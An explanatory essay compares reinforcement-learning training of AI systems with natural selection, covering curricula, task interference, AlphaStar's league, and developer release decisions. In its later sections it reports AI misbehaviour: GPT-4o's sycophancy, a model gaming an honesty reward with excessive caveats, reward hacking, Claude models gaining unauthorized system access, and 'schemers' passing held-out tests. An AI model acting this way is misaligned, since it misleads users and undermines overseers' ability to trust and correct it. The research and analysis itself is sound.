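Training that favours some difficulties over others can still climb a fixed function at each step, provided a prompt's chance of selection depends only on the policy's current success rate on it. For instance, sampling prompts in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ would cancel GRPO's multiplier and leave the plain success rate. NVIDIA's curriculum doesn't meet this condition because its sampling also depends on the step number and on earlier measurements. Two identical policies at different points in training would get different updates, so the updates can't all follow the slope of one fixed function. A task dropped as solved also stops contributing to the update, so the policy can lose that skill without penalty unless a related task preserves it.

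Some developers adjust the rewards during training. NVIDIA's largest Nemotron 3 model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), learned partly from a specialist model trained to follow instructions and avoid false statements. While training the specialist, the team repeatedly recalibrated the reward for declining to answer, to balance accuracy against made-up answers. Declining to answer the same question could therefore earn different rewards at different times.

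### Interference between tasks

Tasks that share a model's parameters affect each other's training. Wu, Samanta and colleagues measured the size of each task's gradients in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025). They used GRPO to train three models with 3 or 7 billion parameters on two mixtures of tasks. One combined programming, competition mathematics, financial questions and a number puzzle. The other combined three sets of mathematics problems of varying difficulty. Each task had the same chance of selection.

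In the 7-billion-parameter model, programming produced squared gradients up to 15 times as large as those from competition mathematics. Basic arithmetic produced squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those from harder problems, which means gradients up to about 5.7 times as large. Despite their larger gradients, programming had some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic had the smallest in the second half of training. Sampling tasks in proportion to their gradients lowered the average test score in five of six comparisons. Wu and colleagues also found that rewards, advantages and text length didn't explain the differences in gradient size between tasks.

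The average reward over these tasks is still a single function. Gradient descent moves fastest where that function is steepest, which doesn't change the function. In a run of limited length, however, sampling tasks equally can give them very unequal influence, in proportions no developer chose.

Gradients can also point in opposing directions. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, using about 8,000 prompts in each of three domains. They rewarded right answers in mathematics, and used a reward model's score for chat and the share of constraints met for instruction following. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two passes over each domain's data.

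Training on one domain after another worked poorly. A Qwen model that learned mathematics before chat ended up 9.6 points worse at chat than a model trained on chat alone. The team thinks this is because mathematics training makes answers less varied, which leaves less room for exploration afterwards. A model that learned chat first scored only 1.3 points below the mathematics-only model at mathematics, but its chat performance dropped sharply. When the domains were mixed in every batch, even a model trained on 90% mathematics was worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone.

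Their remedy builds on a 2020 method called gradient surgery. Suppose one task's preferred step is $(3, 0)$ and another's is $(-1, 1)$. The sum is $(2, 1)$, which helps the first task but slightly harms the second. Surgery removes from each step the part that opposes the other, leaving $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their sum, $(1.5, 2.5)$, helps both. The modular version does this separately for each component of the network, because conflicts are often confined to a few components. These are the average scores over all tests after training on mathematics and chat:

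| Method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 25.9 | 40.4 |
| Surgery on the whole gradient | 30.1 | 44.2 |
| Surgery on each component | 30.2 | 44.9 |

Most of the benefit came from surgery, and doing it by component added little. But when instruction following was added as a third domain, the modular version had a clearer lead on Llama, at 32.6 against 30.3. On Qwen, about two-thirds of the improvement over plain mixing came from a single chat test, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3.

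Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ASTOR*, changed the mixture during training instead. Their four programming tasks were predicting a program's inputs and outputs, writing code, writing tests, and describing code changes. The rewards were, respectively, correct execution, the share of tests passed, the share of code that the tests exercise, and similarity to a reference description, each combined with a reward for format. ASTOR gives a task more of the batch if its rewards vary a lot, which suggests that the policy still has something to learn, and if its gradient agrees with those of other tasks. It also adjusts the drift penalty for each task. Averages over ten measures of performance were:

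| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 34.3 | 41.2 |
| A separate specialist for each task | 38.1 | 43.3 |
| ASTOR | 38.7 | 44.3 |

One model trained with ASTOR slightly outperformed four specialists, so interference isn't inevitable. Training on one task can also help or hurt another. Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate at writing code on the first try was 24.4%. Training it only on writing tests raised that rate to 36.3%, while training it only on descriptions of code changes lowered it to 19.3%. Yet in the joint run, the gradient for writing tests persistently conflicted with those of the other tasks. Evidently, two tasks can build some of the same skills even when their gradients conflict at a given step.

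As with the losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, conflicting gradients don't by themselves imply several objectives. The methods for handling these conflicts give more reason to doubt that the objective is unitary. After gradient surgery, a step generally doesn't follow the gradient of the average reward. Under ASTOR, a task's share of training also depends on how the policy is doing on the other tasks, much as the value of a trait can depend on what else is in the population.

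### Specialists trained apart and merged

Joint training still has practical advantages. NVIDIA found that training Nemotron 3 Super on a single environment severely lowered its scores on other benchmarks, while training on all of them together gave stable gains. But as NVIDIA added more environments for Ultra, each contributed fewer samples to a batch, and balancing them became harder. NVIDIA therefore followed Ultra's joint training with a stage that used more than ten specialist teachers, for areas such as software engineering, office work and chat. The search specialist learned from example searches rather than by reinforcement.

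To merge the specialists, NVIDIA had the main model, the student, write its own answers and used the specialist for each domain to score them token by token. The score for a token $y_t$ following text $s_t$ is

$$\log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. A token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.3 scores 0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, it scores −1.39. The average score is highest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. NVIDIA then trained new specialists from the merged model and repeated the process once.

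Several later developers use versions of this method. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven. The Motif team turned off the environments' grading during the merger, so the final objective rewards only agreement with the teachers, which had earlier been trained with rewards for solving tasks. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers chose merging because domains are hard to balance in joint training. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) adds that training on one domain after another may make the result depend on the order.

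Merging still requires setting weights, since NVIDIA's formula has one for each domain. *Open-MOPD* (2026) finds that imbalance returns when domains differ in answer length or in the gap between teacher and student. Specialists also aren't always better. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), ordinary joint training on four reasoning tasks averaged 47.7, against 44.7 for the specialists, though the joint run was longer.

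DeepSeek first trained specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and search, and others for writing and general questions. It then trained the final model on the specialists' answers. That model was only slightly worse than the specialists, and a later stage of joint reinforcement learning practically closed the gap.

### Is reward a shared content?

The environments can look like unrelated objectives that share only the word "reward", because a valid data format, a repaired program and a customer's unblocked credit card have no natural common unit. *ASTOR* requires only that a computer can calculate a single number for each task. GRPO also removes the units by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a developer multiplied every reward in one environment by ten, the mean and the standard deviation would grow by the same factor and the advantages would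 stay the same. The environment's share of the batch would matter, but the size of its rewards would not. The same change would make that environment's updates ten times as large under DeepSeek's version, which omits the division.

Alternatively, all the environments could be described as sharing one objective, earning reward. This description has some merit because a check can accept results that its designer didn't want. In NVIDIA's software tasks, the agent could have passed the tests by copying the official repair from the repository's later history, so the team deleted that history and blocked commands that could download it. "Get the check to accept the result" covers both an honest repair and a copied one, whereas "repair the program" does not. A policy that could work out what each check accepts could also use that strategy in every environment, including new ones.

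That description is as general as "leave more copies of your genes". At a more specific level, each new environment adds a new objective. Fitness also still has a better claim than reward to measuring one thing, since a reward of 1 for a valid format and a reward of 1 for a proof are equal only because a developer assigned them the same number.

Whether varied training leads a model to seek reward itself is a separate, empirical question about the goal it learns. A policy with a different aim for each environment could earn the same rewards throughout training as one that always aims to satisfy the check, as with the two maze agents.

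## AlphaStar's league: rewards that depend on the other players

A program can check who won a game as easily as it checks the answer to a mathematics problem, and the rules for winning can stay the same throughout training. But whether a strategy wins depends on the opponent. If the opponent is also learning, a strategy that earns reward this week may earn none next week. This is probably the kind of training most similar to frequency-dependent selection.

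The best-known large example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, and they can't see most of what the other side is doing. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the system as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without any restrictions on the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that it outranked 99.8% of ranked human players.

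AlphaStar's basic reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but its full loss is a weighted sum, as InstructGPT's was. The policy first learned to imitate 971,000 human games. Reinforcement learning then penalized drift from that imitation policy and sometimes paid extra for constructing buildings in the same order as a human player. These additions mattered a great deal. In the team's smaller experiments, agents reached a test Elo of 1540 with all the human data and only 149 without any. (Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.)

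### Why self-play can go in circles

The simplest way to find an opponent for a learning policy is self-play, in which the policy plays against its latest version. This has worked very well in chess and Go, but it can fail in games like rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to another.

Suppose a population contains 50% rock players, 30% paper players and 20% scissors players. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Against a random opponent, rock earns the share of scissors minus the share of paper, or 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The other payoffs follow in the same way, and they change as the population does:

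| Rock, paper and scissors players | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 30%, 20%, 50% | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

In the first row paper does best, so paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors does best, and then rock. In the standard model of selection, where the growth rate of each type's share equals its payoff minus the average payoff, the population passes through all three mixes and returns to the first. The average payoff is zero in every row, because each win is another player's loss. Although the rules of the game never change, no fixed score of the population could rise throughout the cycle, because the population ends at the mix where it started.

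Some bacteria go through a similar cycle, which Sotala describes in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, the 2023 post denying that selection has a single objective. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can kill off competitors that have neither. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With no toxin around, making the antidote wastes energy too, so bacteria that make neither take over, and then those that make both have the advantage again.

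A single policy can go through the same cycle in self-play. If it mostly plays rock, training against itself moves it to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the fourth is no better than the first.

### How the league works

One remedy is to play all past versions equally often, so that a policy can't forget how to beat any of them. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the resulting policies approaches an equilibrium. But a strong policy then spends many games on opponents it beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues therefore chose opponents according to how hard they were to beat. If $x_B$ is the learner's current win rate against player $B$, the chance of facing $B$ is

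$$P(B) = \frac{(1-x_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-x_C)^p}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates $C$, and a larger $p$ concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. Take $p = 2$ and three opponents that the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It meets them in 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. If it then learns to beat the third 80% of the time, the shares become 3%, 83% and 13%. The second opponent now takes up most of the training, although the learner's results against it are the same as before.

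The league had twelve learners of three types, with equal numbers for each of the game's three playable races:

| Type | Learners | Opponents | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Current main agents (35%), all past players (50%), and past main agents they can no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them while the exploiter rarely wins | Whenever a copy joins the league |
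| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | A 25% chance whenever a copy joins |

From time to time, a frozen copy of each learner joined the league as a new player. An exploiter's copy joined when the exploiter beat its targets in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. Over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players.

All three types of agent received the same reward for winning, but they faced different opponents, so the reward favoured different strategies. A main exploiter could succeed with a trick that beat the current main agents but lost to everyone else. The main agents then played against copies of that exploiter and had to learn a defence. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. DeepMind wanted only the main agents as a finished product and designed the other agents to help them improve.

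Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in a simplified setting with one map and one race. The first comparison used main agents alone and varied how they chose opponents. To measure forgetting, the team recorded each agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions gave it the most trouble, averaged over training:

| Opponents during training | Test Elo | Worst win rate against a past version |
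|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, the hardest more often | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1540 | about 70% |

Self-play produced nearly the best Elo, but on average the agent lost more often than not to at least one of its own predecessors, which someone looking only at Elo would have missed.

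Adding main exploiters then raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. A measure of how hard the whole league was to exploit rose with the same additions, from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. In the full-scale run, main exploiters became less successful over time, but their targets had become more robust, so this didn't mean the exploiters were learning less. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes a later method that gives exploiters specific goals, which makes them much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's were.

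### Ranked games and cyclic games

Chess and rock-paper-scissors are extremes, and most games lie somewhere between them. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, made this precise. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be how well player $v$ does against player $w$. In a ranked game (they say "transitive"), every player has a rating $f$, and only the difference in ratings matters:

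$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

In a cyclic game, each player's results average to zero over all opponents, so an advantage against one opponent comes with a disadvantage against another. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric, zero-sum, two-player game is the sum of a ranked game and a cyclic one.

Suppose player A beats B by 0.5, meaning that A's wins minus its losses average 0.5 per game. B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. Each player's rating is its average result against all three players, counting a draw against itself. A gets (0.5 − 0.2)/3 = 0.1, B gets 0 and C gets −0.1. These ratings predict that A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.1, and A beats C by 0.2, but A, the top-rated player, actually loses to C, the bottom-rated one. Subtracting the predictions from the real results leaves only a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by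 0.4.

The ratings also depend on who is playing. If half the population are C players and a quarter each are A and B, then B has the highest rating, at 0.125 compared with A's 0.025. In a purely ranked game, changing the population would shift all the ratings by the same amount, without changing their order.

Self-play suits ranked games, where a policy that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Because the opponents improve along with the policy, the learning signal stays stronger than it would against a fixed opponent. Under the Elo model, the signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of winning. This product is 0.25 in an even match but about 0.01 against an opponent the policy beats 99% of the time. In a ranked game, changing the opponent doesn't change which policy is best.

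When a game has a large cyclic part, it is unclear what the policy should improve at. Balduzzi and colleagues write that "we want agents to increase in strength, but against whom is unclear". One of their test games is Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and the larger stake wins each area. A split of (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 4, 2) in the first two areas, (4, 4, 2) beats (6, 3, 1) in the last two, and (6, 3, 1) beats (5, 5, 0) in the first and third, which completes a cycle.

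Their solution is to judge a whole population of players instead of one. Their method trains each strong player against the strong players it already beats or ties with, which makes the population more varied. It produced better populations than three alternatives in Blotto and a related game. The final player from self-play did worst in both games. When the team counted every player self-play had produced, self-play still did worst in the related game but slightly beat two of the alternatives in Blotto.

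Vinyals and colleagues searched AlphaStar's league for rock-paper-scissors cycles, trios in which each player won at least 70% of its games against the next. Among the players of one race, they found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, so the main agents had made progress on something close to a single ranking.

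### Hide-and-seek: a ladder of new challenges

Opponents that keep changing can also lead a learner somewhere new. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. After that, each hider received 1 at every moment when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Apart from a penalty for leaving the area, there was no other reward, and nothing paid the agents for touching a box or a ramp. They learned to use both:

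| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| At first | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the area, far from the shelter |
| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
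| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The team had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. Agents could ride a box because the simulation let them push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground.

Baker and colleagues call such a sequence an autocurriculum, because the learners set each other challenges that a teacher would otherwise have to design. They compare it to an evolutionary arms race. A shelter with unlocked ramps nearby was a good hiding place at 50 million games and a poor one soon after 100 million, although the scoring rule hadn't changed. Unlike the rock players, the hiders didn't return to an earlier strategy. They added a defence against each new attack and mostly kept the older ones.

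Fewer stages appeared when the team varied the playing area less from game to game, so competition alone didn't guarantee the full sequence. The reward was also a poor measure of skill. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to stop box-riding, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

### When every learner loses

In hide-and-seek, one side always gains what the other loses, but in other games all the learners in a population can become worse off together. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a population of learners that play the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn $b$ each, and two defectors earn $c$ each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns $b + c$, and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns $c$ more in that round,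 whatever the partner does.

Take $b = 20$ and $c = 1$. If partners meet at random, every learner's reward pushes it towards defection, and the whole population ends up defecting. If almost everyone cooperated at first, the average reward would fall from nearly 20 to 1. The same thing happened to the bushes that evolved trunks, but through natural selection instead of reinforcement learning.

The result changes if two players stay together only when both cooperate. Over two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is then

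$$b\,\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2c$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ is the variance in how often members of the population cooperate. If half of them cooperate 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, the variance is 0.16 and cooperating has an advantage of 20 × 0.16 − 2 = 1.2. If everyone cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and the advantage is −2. The average rate of cooperation is 50% in both populations, and the payoffs for each round are identical, but learning goes in opposite directions.

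Russell and colleagues also cite earlier work that formally connects this kind of reinforcement learning with the replicator equation, the standard model of selection under which the rock-paper-scissors population cycled. For learners that face one another, the comparison with evolution therefore has a mathematical basis beyond a single step.

### Language models that train one another

*SPIRAL* (2025) also applies self-play to language models, using zero-sum games to encourage reasoning.

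Developers can also have one model write problems for another to solve. The writer should be rewarded for problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so a natural choice of reward is $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the solver's success rate. DeepMind used the same function to match struggling AlphaStar agents with opponents near their own level. With this reward, the writer gets 0.25 for a problem that the solver answers correctly half the time and 0.09 for one it answers correctly 10% of the time. If training raises those success rates to 90% and 50%, the rewards for the same two problems become 0.09 and 0.25.

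If a program checks the solver's answers, only the solver's mix of problems changes, as in NVIDIA's curriculum. So one training run can contain a learner whose scores depend entirely on another learner, and a solver whose scores for individual answers don't.

People's preferences can also contain cycles, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the split into ranked and cyclic parts to the preferences that developers use to align language models. The usual reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which has the same form as Elo, so it can't represent the cyclic part. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three judgments. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that the split is unique for a given population of strategies, so a developer could in principle keep the cyclic part as a separate term instead of treating it as noise.

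### Is winning at Go like reproducing?

A commenter on Sotala's post agreed that fitness isn't one stationary thing, but thought it quite similar to reinforcement learning with several agents. Early in training, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, might favour a tactic that works against weak networks. The tactic stops earning reward once all the networks have learned to defend against it.

Sotala replied that AlphaGo is still rewarded for winning, and only how it wins has changed. The bacteria seemed different, because selection first favours making a toxin and then not making it. Sotala thought a closer match would be an AlphaGo rewarded for winning until it won consistently, then for losing, then for winning again. The commenter answered that winning positions look different against different tactics, just as surviving and reproducing look different under different hazards. Sotala didn't think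 winning positions differed much, since the winner always has more territory.

Sotala compares a result for AlphaGo, losing, with a trait of bacteria, making a toxin. Rewarding AlphaGo for losing would be like selection rewarding bacteria for leaving fewer descendants than their rivals, which never happens. The toxin is equivalent to a tactic, and a tactic can change from good to bad in a game, just as the toxin can among bacteria. Paper was the best choice in the first row of the rock-paper-scissors table and the worst in the third. So the commenter is right if both cases are described at the same level. Philosophers of biology have a related disagreement. Jeler explains in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* that some define selection by differences in fitness and others by the causal role of a particular trait.

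Another commenter pointed out that the two levels are connected. Animals that experience a cold climate and then a warm one have been selected all along for "long fur if cold, short fur if warm", and some animals do adjust their fur this way. But a species that stays in the cold long enough tends to lose its adaptations to heat. AlphaStar's self-play agents similarly lost some of their ability to beat old opponents, and the league prevented this by bringing those opponents back.

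Sotala is still right that winning at Go is unusually well defined, since a program can score the final board without knowing anything about the players. Two-player zero-sum games also have a fixed standard that reproduction lacks, which is how much a policy loses to its worst possible opponent. A player who mixes rock, paper and scissors in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20% loses an average of 0.3 per game to an opponent who always plays paper. An equal mix loses nothing on average to any opponent. These numbers don't depend on who is in the population. All three mixes in the table lose 0.3 to their worst opponent, so going all the way round the circle makes no progress by this standard.

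League training roughly aims at this standard. Vinyals and colleagues describe their emphasis on the hardest opponents as approximately maximizing the worst-case result, though it covers only the opponents the league has found so far. In biology, nobody can list a bush's possible rivals or what they might do to it.

However, the fixed standard comes from the rules of the game, and other kinds of machine learning may not have a useful one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the policy that does best against its worst opponent is to defect every time. If all the learners in the example did this, they would earn 1 each instead of 20.

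## The GPT-4o sycophancy update: developers as a second selecting process

No fixed rule determines whether one version of a chatbot is better than another. After reinforcement learning has raised the reward, developers still have to decide whether to release the result, and they can use criteria that the reward left out. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had done well on most of the company's measures, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

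### A new reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the reinforcement learning in such an update uses several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns, as in InstructGPT's formula. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each with new training of this kind.

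The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

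Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of $w$ on feedback and $1-w$ on the primary signal, the frank answer's total is $0.8 - 0.3w$ and the flattering answer's is $0.6 + 0.3w$. If one change raises $w$ from 0 to 0.2, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises $w$ by another 0.2, to 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

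OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The two explanations are compatible, because a thumbs-up records what someone thought of one answer at the time, and people may well approve of encouragement that they later regret following. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

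### Good numbers and uneasy testers

OpenAI had four ways of judging the update:

| Criterion | What it covered | Verdict on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Several signals, now including thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Less resistance to sycophantic answers than before |
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
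| Expert testers on the staff | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Some felt that it was slightly off |

The offline tests had no specific check for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than a few subjective doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

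The user trial was also a less independent check than it looks, because it counted the same kind of clicks that the new reward signal used. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well in the trial regardless of the training's other effects.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unsatisfactory. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

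OpenAI had no formula for weighing satisfied users against uneasy testers. Afterwards, it committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even if user trials look good, added sycophancy tests, and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. The April update might well have failed under those rules. The developers' standard therefore fails two of the five tests, because it didn't put candidates on one scale and changed after a candidate exposed its weaknesses.

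### Three days of training undone

OpenAI withdrew a finished model, but developers can also discard part of a training run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company did this in February 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. During reinforcement learning, the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that did not mention one, a habit that came from environments whose prompts did. The model also kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training.

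Those caveats were an improvement by the measure that gradient descent was optimizing, but people judged the model's answers by a different measure and discarded the updates.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April the company made a larger intervention, freezing all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilding the software behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

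Human reviewers vetting the environments also wrongly dismissed some of the automated monitors' correct warnings as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic intervened again in the summer, after it found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. None of its tests had given a model a task with no permitted solution and conflicting signs about whether the exercise was simulated or real. The company has since added tests aimed at these behaviours,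 so its criteria, like OpenAI's, changed in response to a failure.

### What held-out tests select for

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 post by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, considers how this second process affects a model's motivations. It starts with a simplified case in which developers release the model immediately after reinforcement learning, so reward alone determines which motivations influence the released model. No model fits that process better than a reward-seeker, which does whatever it believes will earn reward.

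Real developers also examine the model before they release it, and may look at test results, study its internal activity or talk to it. Mallen and Shlegeris call these held-out signals, because training does not reward the model for them directly. In one such check, an "honest test", developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, and the developers then try to remove that tendency. So the disposition that earns the most reward in training is no longer the one developers are most likely to keep.

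But a model that wants to be released, perhaps because it has a long-term goal it can only pursue afterwards, has a reason to refuse the offer. Mallen and Shlegeris call a model with such a goal a schemer. Suppose that training could produce 100 equally likely models, of which 78 are reward-seekers, 20 have the intended motivations and 2 are schemers. A test rejects 90% of the reward-seekers and, by mistake, 10% of the others:

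| Motivation | Share before the test | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | 78% | 28% |
| Intended | 20% | 65% |
| Scheming | 2% | 7% |

The test makes a well-motivated model the most likely result, but it also more than triples the chance that the released model is a schemer. Better tests could also catch schemers, and a schemer may lack the skill or the knowledge of its situation to pass. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore describe this as a risk of developer iteration, not its expected outcome.

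Developers can also make a held-out signal less useful by using it too often. If they keep adjusting training until the model passes, they may teach it to recognize and pass tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic tried to prevent a similar problem in 2026 when it added a monitor to its high-risk training environments. It modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

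The argument is theoretical, and the post describes itself as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed and removed behaviour that the training reward had encouraged, as the argument predicts. In the GPT-4o case, the trait passed the user trial because the trial favoured agreeable answers, as the reward did, and inspection counteracts the reward only where the two measure different things.

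### When model families evolve

Developers also select across generations, because a company often builds its next model from parts of an earlier one. Dalla Riva sets out the conditions under which this counts as evolution in the biological sense:

- Heredity: new models inherit a good deal from their parents, such as parameters, architecture, data or training recipe.
- Variation: the inherited parts change, and the changes affect which distinctions the models draw.
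- Selection: developers are more likely to copy, keep or build on a model if it performs well as a whole.

In this scheme, the organism is a whole trained model, and gradient descent within one run corresponds to the organism's development, not to natural selection. GPT-4o's history roughly meets the three conditions. Successive updates shared a recipe but differed in their details, and OpenAI replaced the April update with the earlier version.

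Selection between models can preserve distinctions that next-token prediction barely rewards. A proof's validity may have little effect on the probability of its next word, but it matters a great deal on a mathematics test. If a laboratory builds on whichever model does best on that test, it selects for models that can tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

To conclude that such selection pushes towards a fixed target, Dalla Riva must also assume that a model's success does not depend on which other models exist, and that the tasks that determine success stay roughly the same. Both assumptions often fail for commercial chatbots. Customers compare a model with its rivals, so a model with the same score may win business one month and lose it the next. OpenAI changed its release criteria within days of the April update. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible for small experimental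 populations than for commercial markets. In a simulated population of tiny language models, selection exerted a weak but persistent pressure towards lower expected error.

### Automating the developer

A computer can take over part of the developers' role. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method that works as follows:

1. Several networks train in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size $\eta$.
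2. From time to time, the system scores each network on the measure that the developers care about.
3. A network that scores badly copies the parameters and hyperparameters of a better one.
4. The system slightly changes the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

The second step can use a different score from the loss minimized in the first. A small example in the same paper shows how selection can make up for a wrong loss. The real aim is to maximize $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, with both parameters starting at 0.9. One worker's loss contains only $\theta_0^2$ and the other's only $\theta_1^2$. If they train separately, each brings one parameter to 0 and leaves the other at 0.9, for a score of $1.2 - 0.81 = 0.39$. If the weaker worker instead copies the better one's parameters every four steps and then slightly changes its own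 loss, they reach the maximum of 1.2.

Jaderberg and colleagues also used the method on English-to-German translation. The networks trained on an ordinary prediction loss, but the system selected them by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations and usually can't be used directly as a loss. BLEU on the test set rose from 22.30 with heavily tuned settings to 22.65. For image generators, the team selected on one version of a quality score and reported results on another, because selecting on the reported version might have overfitted the networks to it, as can happen when a held-out test set is reused too often.

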